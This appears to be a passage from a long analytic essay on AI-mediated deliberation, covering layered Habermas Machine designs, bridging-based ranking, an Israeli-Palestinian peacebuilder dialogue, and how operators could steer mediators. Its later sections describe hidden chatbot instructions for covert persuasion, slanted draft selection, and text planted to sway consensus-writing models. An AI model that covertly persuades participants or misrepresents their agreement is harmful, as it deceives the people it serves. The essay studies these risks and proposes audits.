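The argument about inclusion depends on scale, but the largest groups in the experiments had about five people. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level, which would be easier to check than a single summary of a thousand opinions.

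Layers can also filter out a minority's demand. If 200 of the thousand residents want something the others don't, and chance spreads them evenly, two to a table, they are a minority at every table. If each table's statement leaves their demand out, it never reaches the next level, although a fifth of the town supports it. The minority weights from the small groups suggest that the demand wouldn't disappear completely. But if it weakened a little at each level, it could be hard to recognize after three, much as the call for lower speed limits became a call for driver education after one.

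Reading and writing also take time, however fast the machine is. *Habermolt* (2026), a successor that Bakker helped to write, identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck, since participants have to keep coming back as a discussion develops. Its solution is to have AI agents deliberate for them. This removes most of what little Palomo Hernández found participants still had to do. It also changes what an endorsement means. If the Democrat's agent and the Republican's agent settle on a sentence about immigration that neither person has seen, the two people have not yet agreed to anything. They would still have to read and accept it, which takes the attention the agents were supposed to save.

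People may also be unwilling to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. They were reacting to the idea without having seen any statements, so good experiences might win some of them over. But if only people comfortable with AI take part, the system would lose some of the inclusiveness that is the main argument for it.

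No independent team appears to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments with new groups of people. The closest recent studies test other designs, and they give some reason to doubt that adding a language model always brings people together. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, had groups of three discuss by text how to divide real money between charities. Across two experiments with 879 people, an AI facilitator brought no significant improvement. In the experiment that included groups without a facilitator, people reported average satisfaction of 4.5 with or without one, and felt no more heard when they had one. The groups were evidently getting on well already, which left the AI little to improve.

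*DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people need to talk to each other. It compared 4,088 one-to-one conversations with language models to the group discussions of earlier Deliberative Polls. The polls had narrowed the gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans, but the AI conversations, which lasted ten minutes on average, showed no sign of doing so. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and a Deliberative Poll also gives people balanced briefing materials and much more time, so the comparison can't show that the absence of other people caused the difference.

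A fairly inexpensive experiment could isolate the effect of meeting. Groups drawn from two communities that distrust each other would receive a statement from the Habermas Machine. In half of the groups, chosen at random, the members would discuss the statement together for half an hour before the final vote. Three months later, the researchers would ask everyone whether they still endorsed the statement, what it implied in three specific cases, and how they felt about the other community. If the groups that never met did as well as the others, Sætra would have to give up a good part of his argument.

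## Selecting statements that both sides approve

Bridging-based ranking looks for statements that both sides approve among those participants have already written, whereas the Habermas Machine writes new statements for people to vote on. Participants in bridging-based ranking can't reply to each other, but each side at least reads what the other wrote.

### Two ways to score a statement

The simplest method scores a statement by how well it does in the group that likes it least. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground*, call this max-min agreement. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, the score is:

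a_min(s) = the lowest value of a(s, G) in any group G

The statement with the highest score wins. Suppose 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans vote on three statements about immigration:

| Statement | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Everyone who agrees | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Give legal status to immigrants who are already here. | 95% | 20% | 65% | 20% |
| B. Hire enough judges to settle every immigration case within a year. | 60% | 65% | 62% | 60% |
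| C. Deport everyone who is here illegally. | 5% | 85% | 37% | 5% |

Statement A wins a majority vote because Democrats outnumber Republicans. Max-min agreement selects statement B, which most people on both sides support. Group size doesn't affect the score, so neither side can win by bringing more people.

But somebody has to choose the groups, and every extra group makes the test harder to pass. If the organizers also counted young and old voters as groups, either one could block statement B.

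Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, avoids this problem by working out the sides from the votes. Users write notes that correct a post or add context to it, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. The algorithm fits this formula to their ratings:

v(s, p) ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

v(s, p) is person p's rating of note s, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The general intercept, μ, reflects how readily people call any note helpful, and the person's intercept, i_p, reflects how much more or less generous that person is than others. The slant factors, f_p and f_s, place the person and the note on a line from one side to the other. Their product is positive if both lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. The note's intercept, i_s, is the approval left after accounting for the other terms, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

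Suppose people on the left have a slant of −1, people on the right have a slant of +1, μ is 0.2, and nobody is unusually generous. Ninety people on the left rate a note helpful, and ten on the right rate it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings if the note has a slant of −0.5 and an intercept of 0.3:

left: 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

right: 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to be labeled "helpful", according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). This note fails even though 90% of its raters liked it. A note that 70% of raters on each side found helpful would have no slant and an intercept of 0.5, so it would pass.

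Real intercepts are lower than in this example because the algorithm penalizes large values, and penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as slants. *Birdwatch* (2022), an early paper on the method, explains that this makes the algorithm attribute as much of the ratings as possible to slant before giving the note any credit. As a result, a note can fail because too few people have rated it, even if the two sides agree. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that every note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. Of the roughly 530,000 notes that fell short only on the intercept, a third would pass with more ratings of the same quality.

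X also gives each person only one slant number, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out. One number can capture the main division among raters, but a note that both left and right approve could still divide religious people from secular ones.

### Polis and Community Notes

Konya and colleagues trace the first use of bridging-based ranking to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. Its best-known use in politics is Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on other people's by agreeing, disagreeing or abstaining. The software groups people who vote alike, then searches for statements likely to win approval in every group.

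vTaiwan, a project in which citizens and officials work on digital legislation, first tried this in August 2015 on the question of how to regulate Uber, according to the Computational Democracy Project. The instructions on vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the page for the discussion, asked people to begin with "I feel" and told them they didn't need to respond to anyone else's view. About 3,000 people took part over four weeks and produced a handful of points of consensus, Shareable reports.

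The consultation didn't settle the dispute with Uber. In December 2016, Taiwan's legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from T$150,000 to T$25 million (about $780,000), in a bill that Fortune (2016) described as targeting Uber. Uber later had its drivers obtain taxi licenses, while riders kept using the app. The consultation may have influenced that outcome.

More recently, vTaiwan used Polis in a consultation on AI regulation and found five opinion groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a method in which the statements that divided people online are then discussed in person, with moderators inviting members of different groups to explain their reasons. This seems sensible, because people don't need a meeting to discuss what they already agree on.

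Community Notes is much larger, with about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. Meta runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and began testing it in sixteen Latin American countries in September 2026. Meta reports more than 1.4 million contributors but only a little over 50,000 notes (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). On X, about 10% of notes get published. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

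Eight AI bots now write 50% of the Community Notes on X, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Human raters still decide which notes to show, a principle that Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) present as central to the design in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*. But raters can find the same correction helpful without agreeing on policy. They may accept that a politician misquoted a crime figure and still want opposite laws.

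### A dialogue during a war

From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues used bridging-based ranking for a much harder task: to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, people who work for organizations that promote peace. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of such organizations. The October 7, 2023 attack and the war that followed had damaged trust even among peacebuilders.

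The dialogues took place on Remesh, a platform made by Konya's employer. The United Nations has used it for more than 60 "collective dialogues" in places such as Yemen, Iraq and Libya. A moderator sends everyone the same question. Participants answer anonymously in their own words, then vote on a sample of other people's answers, and an algorithm predicts how they would have voted on the rest.

The organizers first held three separate dialogues. The first, for Israeli Jews, had at least 70 active participants. The second, for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, had at least 28, and the third, for Palestinian citizens of Israel, had at least 13. Israeli Jews went first because the parties had unequal power and whichever group started would have no results from the others to reassure it.

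Each group described its values, its hopes for the future and its "red lines", meaning things it would not do itself or accept from the other side. Some of these matched. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organizers shared points like these with all sides before the joint dialogue.

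One red line for Israeli Jews was any "justification" of the October 7 attack. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organizers and other stakeholders reviewed this, some worried that it would also forbid people to explain why the attack happened. They agreed that calling the attack morally right crossed the line, but analyzing its causes did not. A vote on the original sentence might have recorded high agreement without revealing that people could understand "justification" in two ways.

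About 138 people then took part in the joint dialogue, in Hebrew, Arabic and English, with machine translation of one another's statements. The organizers turned their answers into a list of shared statements in four steps.

1. Participants answered questions and voted on each other's answers.
2. The researchers selected answers in two ways. They took those with a high max-min score, and also those with a high intercept and little slant in the Community Notes formula.
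3. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced the selected answers to distinct ideas and wrote a short statement of each in all three languages, with instructions to keep to the style of the participants. Native speakers checked the wording, and representatives of every side reviewed the list.
4. Participants voted on the finished statements, with no AI predictions in the count.

The researchers published ten of the resulting statements, five addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region. All ten had the support of at least 84% of voters in each of the three groups, and nine had at least 90%.

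### How specific the statements are

"An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" ranked first among the demands by a wide margin. It doesn't set any terms, but anyone could tell whether it had been met. "Recognize both sides' trauma" is much harder to check, because a government could include one sentence about it in a speech and claim to have done it.

Another statement reads "We must all demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion". This position clearly belongs to one side of Israeli politics, but the statement leaves open which land counts as occupied. The English and Arabic versions use "demand", while the Hebrew version uses "call for", so people who voted in different languages endorsed slightly different sentences.

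None of the ten statements mentions borders, Jerusalem or refugees, which a peace treaty would have to deal with. One is a call to recognize "the right of self-determination for both peoples", but supporters of two separate states and of a confederation could both sign that.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually easier to find agreement on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on concrete ones, so a method that looks only at agreement may favor statements too bland to use in a peace agreement. There is some evidence against a related worry, that vague statements win because each side reads its own view into them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored Polis statements by the lower of their approval rates in two opposing groups and found that more ambiguous statements did not do better. This does not resolve the concern about bland statements,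 because a clear statement can still commit neither side to anything difficult.

The researchers also acknowledge that they had no comparison group and so can't say what the method added, that machine translation may have changed the meaning of some answers, and that people without reliable internet access couldn't take part. Participants disagreed about the format. One felt able to "share openly, without fear of being judged", while another wanted people to "see each other's faces". Several complained that it went too fast.

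### What became of the demands

ALLMEP promised to take the demands to governments, and one of them has been partly met. The peacebuilders had asked for an international fund to lay the foundations of a lasting solution. In June 2026, the foreign ministers of the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada announced such a fund in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on the launch of the International Peace Fund* (2026). Each country contributed £1 million, according to Arab News' *UK, Australia and Canada launch $4 million fund for Israeli-Palestinian peace efforts* (2026). The $4 million total is about 30 cents for each of the 13.5 million people ALLMEP counts in the region.

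The idea for the fund predates the dialogue. ALLMEP says it first conceived the fund in 2004, and the timeline in ALLMEP's *Supporting Civil Society Peacebuilding* goes back to a 2009 bill in the US Congress. The demand to include civil society in peace talks was not new either. In a letter that CIDSE (2024) dates to May 21, eight days before the planned date of the joint session, ALLMEP had already asked the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, to recognize civil society's role. So the participants may have sincerely agreed with these two demands to world leaders, but at least two of the five were already policies of the network that recruited them.

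In June 2026, Israeli and Palestinian groups issued an eight-point call that again included a ceasefire, a halt to settlements, the reconstruction of Gaza and support for civil society, according to Newswav's *Israeli and Palestinian groups urge world not to abandon two-state solution*. This is some sign that the agreement lasted, but it shows only that the movement still makes these demands. The 2024 participants were anonymous, so nobody can ask them whether they still agree or what they thought the statements meant.

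ALLMEP has also expanded the project, known as AI Pulse. The network reports in *AI Pulse* that about 500 civil society leaders took part in a dialogue and poll in June 2025, and that it now studies the general public in Israel and Palestine. It hopes to hold a dialogue between the two publics. Until that happens, the project won't have shown that agreement on the statements extends to the wider groups.

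### Agreement among people who already work for peace

The most obvious reason for caution is that the participants came from a peace network. Democrats and Republicans who had joined a club for bipartisan cooperation would probably agree on a lot too. In the study, 92% of the Israeli Jewish participants said that everyone must demand an end to the occupation, but this tells us very little about other Israeli Jews. Konya and colleagues say that their findings do not represent the two populations.

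The researchers compare their result with citizens' assemblies, whose recommendations generally win 60 to 95% support. This comparison makes the result look better than it is, because assemblies usually try to resemble the public, while the people in this group had already chosen to work for peace.

The number of voters was also small. About 138 people contributed to the joint dialogue, but only 71 voted on all the statements at the end: 50 Israeli Jews, 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 7 Palestinian citizens of Israel. People who disliked the process may have been less likely to come back and vote.

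The group of Palestinian citizens of Israel had only seven people, so one dissenter would have lowered its agreement to 86%. All seven must therefore have agreed with all nine statements that scored 90% or more. That unanimity is impressive, but two dissenters would have lowered the group's agreement to 71% and changed the headline result.

The 84% figure must have come from the Israeli Jews, because the number of voters in each of the other groups could not produce that percentage. It refers to a statement about pressing governments to negotiate peace. In an earlier version of the paper, Konya and colleagues reported 84% for the statement on ending the occupation and 92% for the one on negotiations. The discrepancy affects which statement Israeli peacebuilders appear to have hesitated over.

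Still, Konya and colleagues recall that many people in early 2024 doubted that a constructive joint dialogue was possible. Peacebuilders on the two sides could have lost faith in each other even if they shared ideals, and the project gave them evidence that the other side still held those ideals.

### Agreement found by searching

A different problem would remain even if the participants were a perfect sample of both populations. Suppose two groups consider 200 statements, and each group strongly supports one in ten of them, with at least 90% in favor. Suppose also that the groups have so little in common that knowing what one supports doesn't help to predict what the other supports. The number of statements that both strongly support will be about:

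200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2

The organizers can truthfully announce two statements with at least 90% support on each side. They might not mention the 36 statements that only one side strongly supports, or the 162 that neither does. If people submit 1,000 statements instead of 200, the organizers can expect to find ten such statements, even though the groups are no closer than before.

The peacebuilders probably had more in common than these two groups. ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) reports that agreement across the groups was generally 60% or more. But it also reports that their priorities differed. Israeli Jews emphasized building relationships and addressing trauma, while Palestinians emphasized justice, self-determination and an end to the occupation. The ten shared statements include both sets of concerns but don't show this difference, so a reader could easily assume that everyone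 gave them the same weight.

Konya and colleagues published only a selection of their results, partly because they feared that someone might use the rest to sow division. That is understandable during a war, but unless readers know how many statements the groups considered and how many failed, they can't tell how hard the researchers had to search for ones that both sides approved.

Searching can also exaggerate support for individual statements. Suppose 70% of a large group supports a statement, but the organizers ask only 14 of its members, chosen at random. The chance that at least 13 of them agree, so that support appears to be 93% or more, is:

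14 × 0.7¹³ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁴ ≈ 0.05

Among 100 statements with this level of support, about five will look far more popular than they are. A search for the most popular statements will tend to pick those five.

A fresh vote corrects this kind of error. If everyone in the group votes on the short list, the lucky statements fall back to 70%. Konya and colleagues' figures of 84 to 96% come from such a vote, so neither lucky samples nor wrong predictions by the algorithm can explain them. The vote also measured support for the sentences GPT-4 had written, rather than just the answers they were based on.

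But a fresh vote doesn't solve the first problem. The two statements that both groups strongly support really are that popular and would win again, but that doesn't show how much the groups agree in general. To measure that, organizers could have both sides vote on a list of questions chosen in advance, including some about borders and refugees, and publish all the answers.

### Shared demands without reconciliation

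The organizers could reply that they weren't trying to measure how far apart the groups were. They chose topics by asking what ALLMEP and its members could use: demands to put to governments and messages to spread in the region. An advocate about to meet a foreign minister needs to know what both sides will endorse, and it doesn't matter much that they disagree about many other things. For this purpose, a short list is useful even if it took a long search to find, just as two parties in a coalition government can pass the few laws they both want.

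This defends the list well, but it doesn't justify everything people might say about it. The peacebuilders begin their letter to world leaders by calling themselves "a united body", whereas the vote showed only that each demand had the support of most participants.

ALLMEP's members have treated trust as necessary even where the two sides agree on demands. ALLMEP's *Shared Priorities for Peace* describes a 2025 meeting where members said that Palestinian and Israeli organizations had to rebuild trust before starting new joint initiatives. The following June, according to AAP's *G7 Leaders Confront Middle East Crisis with Joint Israeli-Palestinian Proposals in Hand*, 150 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders sent the G7 joint recommendations that they had written in working groups in the same building.

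## Who gains from agreement, and who can steer it

A real agreement can still leave one group worse off. The sides in a dialogue often have unequal power, as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did. Whoever runs the mediator also has power, because they decide what both sides read and what outsiders hear about the result.

### How harmony can serve the stronger side

Suppose a hospital's managers mostly belong to one ethnic group and its cleaners to another, and the cleaners earn very little. An AI mediator helps the two groups get along. The cleaners come to like the managers, talk less about pay among themselves, and call off a strike. By the usual measures of contact research, the mediation has worked, but the managers have gained more than the cleaners.

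The general argument goes like this:

1. Friendly contact makes members of a disadvantaged group like the advantaged group more.
2. As they come to like it more, they pay less attention to the inequality between the groups, or trust the other side to put it right.
3. They therefore do less to demand change.
4. The advantaged group rarely gives anything up unless someone demands it.

Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, tested part of this in a laboratory. They divided students into two groups and gave one group the power to distribute course credits at the end. The groups first talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the powerless group expected a fairer division if they had talked about what they had in common. According to a summary that the Association for Psychological Science published under the same title, these students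 had come to like the other group more and were paying less attention to the inequality. But the powerful group favored itself after either conversation.

This supports the claims about liking and attention, but the experiment measured what students expected, not whether they would have protested. To study demands for change, the researchers surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer tended to support change less. The survey can't show what caused what, since people who campaign for Arab rights may make fewer Jewish friends.

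*Beyond prejudice* (Dixon, Levine and colleagues, 2011) contrasts two accounts of how unequal societies become fairer. In one, members of the advantaged group lose their prejudices and stop discriminating. In the other, the disadvantaged organize and force change. That takes anger and a strong sense of "us" and "them", which contact programs try to reduce. One of the paper's examples is the American civil rights movement. On April 1, 1963, President Kennedy opposed introducing a civil rights act. Martin Luther King arrived in Birmingham, Alabama, the next day to lead a mass campaign against segregation, and on May 20 Kennedy told the Department of Justice to draft such an act.

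They also argue that people can discriminate against a group without disliking it. In a survey of white Americans by the sociologist Mary Jackman, 39% felt at least as warmly toward black people as toward white people but also thought the government was already doing enough, or too much, for racial equality.

*Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality* (Dixon, Durrheim and Tredoux, 2007) reports a telephone survey of 1,917 people in South Africa about policies meant to undo the effects of apartheid, such as land redistribution and affirmative action. White people who had more positive contact with black people supported these policies more, while black people who had more positive contact with white people supported them less.

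### A small effect, and another explanation

In *A large-scale test of the link between intergroup contact and support*, Hässler, Ullrich and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern among 12,997 people in 69 countries. There are many ways to measure both contact and support for change, so they calculated the correlation for every combination of their measures.

| Group | Average correlation between contact and support for change | Significant results in the predicted direction |
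|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majorities | 0.20 | 158 of 160 |
| Heterosexual people who are not transgender | 0.23 | 149 of 160 |
| Ethnic minorities | −0.04 | 64 of 160 |
| Sexual and gender minorities | −0.09 | 86 of 120 |

The signs of the correlations match the harmony argument, but the correlation is much stronger among ethnic majorities than among ethnic minorities. Squaring the correlations gives 4% of the variation in support among majorities and less than 0.2% among minorities. One kind of support, willingness to work with the other group for justice, rose with contact in both advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Among disadvantaged groups, contact was most clearly associated with less protest and less talk about injustice within their own group.

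These figures suggest that contact helps overall if change depends mainly on sympathy from the majority. But Dixon and colleagues argue that change depends on pressure from the minority, in which case a small loss of pressure could matter more than a larger gain in sympathy. Hässler and colleagues share some of this worry, pointing out that allies in the majority would have little to support if the minority stopped protesting.

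Friendly contact may not explain the correlations for disadvantaged groups. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies with 213,085 members of such groups. On average, contact correlated at −0.07 with perceiving injustice, −0.06 with taking collective action and −0.07 with supporting policies to repair the inequality. Some of the studies also measured bad experiences with the advantaged group, and in those, the link between good contact and weaker support for change largely disappeared after the researchers took bad contact into account. People with more pleasant encounters tend to have fewer unpleasant ones, and unpleasant ones go with a stronger sense of injustice. The correlations may therefore arise because bad contact increases support for change, rather than because good contact reduces it.

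This is less reassuring for AI mediation, because many mediators remove the unpleasantness. If software rewrites a manager's contemptuous message before a cleaner reads it, she loses evidence of how the managers see her. Reimer and Sengupta say that planned programs of positive contact could reduce awareness of injustice. But their evidence comes almost entirely from surveys taken at one point in time, and none of it comes from AI mediation, and a twenty-minute chat can hardly outweigh what someone experiences at work all week.

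### Contact that names the inequality

Friendly contact can address inequality. Saguy and colleagues recommend encounters that emphasize "both common connections and the problem of unjust group inequalities", and some evidence suggests this works. Shum and colleagues (2025) describe studies in which the member of the advantaged group openly condemned the inequality during a friendly conversation. In one study, contact no longer made disadvantaged participants less willing to act, and in two others it made them more willing.

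An AI could prompt people to discuss inequality, but it can't easily condemn the inequality on their behalf. If it drafts a sentence in which a manager admits that the cleaners' pay is unfair, a cleaner who reads it learns little about what the manager thinks. If the manager believes the pay is fair, it is more honest for the AI to let him say so.

A mediator that names an injustice has to decide what counts as one. That may be easy when one group controls the other's pay. It is much harder with Democrats and Republicans, because each party can point to places where the other holds power, and on many issues each believes it has been wronged. A mediator that raised only one side's grievance would lose the other side's trust, and with some justification.

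An agreement between two sides can pass every test of whether it is real and still harm a third group. In the immigration dispute, the Democrat and the Republican might settle on legal status for some immigrants and faster deportation for the rest. Both could understand the agreement in the same way and still support it a year later. But the immigrants facing deportation, who have the most to lose, can't vote and weren't consulted.

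### Mouffe's case for open conflict

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to seeking consensus, even between equals. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus reflects the balance of power at the time and excludes someone. If the main political parties present their consensus as the only reasonable position, people who reject it have no one to vote for and may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. She wants democracy to turn enemies into adversaries, who try hard to defeat each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

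Mouffe's objection applies much more to some AI mediators than to others. A platform that pairs students who disagree and helps them argue does roughly what she asks for, unlike a system that turns five conflicting opinions into a paragraph beginning "We believe". The adversaries she describes also have something close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus, since each accepts the other's position as legitimate, so she should object much less to a statement that sets out exactly where two sides disagree.

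Her argument is weaker when a group has to act. Neighbors who share a parking lot need one set of rules, and soldiers can't observe two different ceasefire lines. She could still insist that everyone treat the text as a temporary settlement that the losers may reopen, which is easier if the text records who lost.

### Changing what people think

Whoever runs an AI mediator could steer the agreement by changing what the participants think or by changing the record of what they agreed to. Researchers have studied persuasion far more closely than changes to the record.

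In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot like the popular commercial ones that registered voters from three American states used for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions for another eight weeks. One version had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against them.

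Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points. The researchers measured the 21-point shift right after the conversation, so nobody knows how much of it lasted.

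The covert version had few chances to persuade because it brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. Even among those who saw its argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068, perhaps because passing remarks aren't very persuasive.

This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots but much less so about mediators, because people come to a mediator specifically to discuss the disputed issue. In a smaller test from the same project, which is closer to mediation, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, instructed either to give a balanced view or to present social media more favorably. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. The topics differ, so the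 comparison is rough.

An AI mediator that tried to persuade people would probably be better at it than a human mediator. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, but were still less persuasive. They matched it only when the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slowly as a person would.

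That limit cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12, so its advantage probably comes from the amount of information it provides. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell which conversations contained more falsehoods. If a mediator supplies facts during a discussion, an operator who wanted to favor one side could have it offer more facts for that side, and the participants might come away feeling well informed.

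Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A persuasive mediator might therefore win an endorsement that few people would repeat a year later. That endorsement is still enough to influence a decision if it goes straight to a city council.

The companies that build the models have the most influence. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more convincing in an earlier study of almost 77,000 people, also co-written by Hackenburg. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a company could tilt a contest by choosing which positions its models will argue for. A mediator that represents each side to the other has to present both cases equally well, and a company's general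 rules about what its model may say could prevent this even if no one meant to favor a side.

### Changing what the record says

An operator who wants a particular result can easily get it without persuading anyone, as the example of the five people who disagreed about the voting age shows.

Three of the five oppose votes at 16 in national elections, and three favor them in local elections. By choosing to ask about only one kind of election, an operator can accurately report either that the group rejected votes at 16 or that it supported them.

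The choice of drafts works in a similar way. Draft B, the vague statement about "a real say" and "proper preparation", won the earlier election among three drafts. If the operator leaves it out, the remaining contest is:

C (local elections only) against A (every election): 3 to 2

Draft C becomes the group's statement, although only Carol ranked it first. The participants might never know that Draft B existed. In the Habermas Machine, a slanted prediction model could remove a popular draft before anyone read it.

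Finally, whoever summarizes the agreement can misrepresent it. All five endorse Draft B, and the operator issues a press release headlined "Citizens' panel backs votes at 16", even though Bill and Dev both oppose votes at 16.

In all of these cases, surveys before and after would find that nobody had changed their mind, so the methods Velez and colleagues used would detect nothing. Checking how much weight a statement gives to minority opinions wouldn't expose a slanted question either, because that check covers only the opinions people gave in reply. Manipulation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary organizing. Every dialogue needs a question, and an organizer who picks the local elections may simply think a town council can do something about them.

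People other than the operator could also interfere. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies how text planted among the contributions can sway a model that writes consensus statements.

### Simulated participants agree too much

Replacing some real participants with language models would save time and money. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested how well groups of language models imitate real ones.

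The task was a well-known logic puzzle. People see several cards, each showing a letter or a number, and must decide which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers. Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed the puzzle by text and created one AI agent for each person. Each agent started from that person's first answer, and the agents then discussed the puzzle among themselves.

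Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had said something, 51% ended with everyone giving the same answer. The matching groups of agents did so 85% of the time with the model in its ordinary chat mode and 96% of the time in a mode that reasons at length before replying. The agents' agreement wasn't a sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words to make the puzzle harder for the model to recognize, 99% of the reasoning groups still reached consensus, and 74% of all these groups agreed on a wrong answer.

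A developer might test a new mediator on simulated groups, find that 85% of them agree, and compare this with 51% for people who had no mediator. The difference of 34 percentage points might exist only because simulated groups agree more readily than people, and not because the mediator helped. Running more simulations wouldn't help, since they would all have the same bias.

The developer can't correct for the bias by subtracting 34 points, because its size may depend on the topic. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, which has no correct answer. There the agents changed their opinions less than the students had. The discussion involved only 20 people in five groups, so this is weak evidence at most, but political disputes are more like the hiring discussion than a card puzzle.

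Simulated groups also have few silent members. About a fifth of the people in the original discussions never posted a message, while almost every simulated agent posted at least one. In a dialogue between hostile groups, the silent members may be the ones who disagree most or feel least safe.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest protection against a misleading record is to publish the dissent. The operator would print the group statement with the question, the losing drafts, the number of people who rejected the statement, and their reasons in their own words. That would make it hard to claim that the panel backed votes at 16. But in a group of five, neighbors may guess who wrote an anonymous objection, and in a violent conflict that could be dangerous. Publishing everything can also help people who want to inflame a dispute, which is partly why Konya and colleagues held back some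 of their results.

A mediator can also report that a group didn't agree and treat this as a finding rather than a failure, which removes some of the pressure to produce bland wording. However, customers who pay for a mediator usually want an agreement, and a company that often reports none may lose them. Deadlock also tends to favor whoever benefits from the current arrangement. If the hospital's dialogue about pay ends without agreement, the cleaners' pay stays the same, so the managers could get what they want by refusing every proposal. A useful report would list the proposals each side refused.

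Independent audits could catch some kinds of steering. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by repeatedly giving the system the same prompts. For a mediator that writes group statements, auditors could submit three opinions for a policy and two against, then reverse the numbers and see whether the statement changes to match. Such checks are necessary because users are bad at noticing covert persuasion. When asked on a five-point scale whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, people who had the covertly persuasive one gave ratings only 0.13 points higher than the comparison group did. But an operator can change a system's instructions after an audit, and testing a model's answers won't reveal which questions the operator chose not to ask.

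The participants themselves can reject a text. Tessler and colleagues rely on this freedom in defending the Habermas Machine, and it does protect people from a statement that plainly misrepresents them, though less so when the alternative is no statement at all. A stronger right would be to add a draft or change the question. If Bill could put Draft B back on the ballot, it would beat Draft C by 4 to 1. But everyone would have more to read, and a well-organized side could flood the ballot with its own drafts.

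People also have to want to use these rights. If the harmony argument is even partly correct, cleaners who have just spent a pleasant afternoon with the managers will be less inclined to turn down a weak pay offer. The operator could give them a week to talk it over among themselves before they vote, since the warmth from a short session may well have faded by then.
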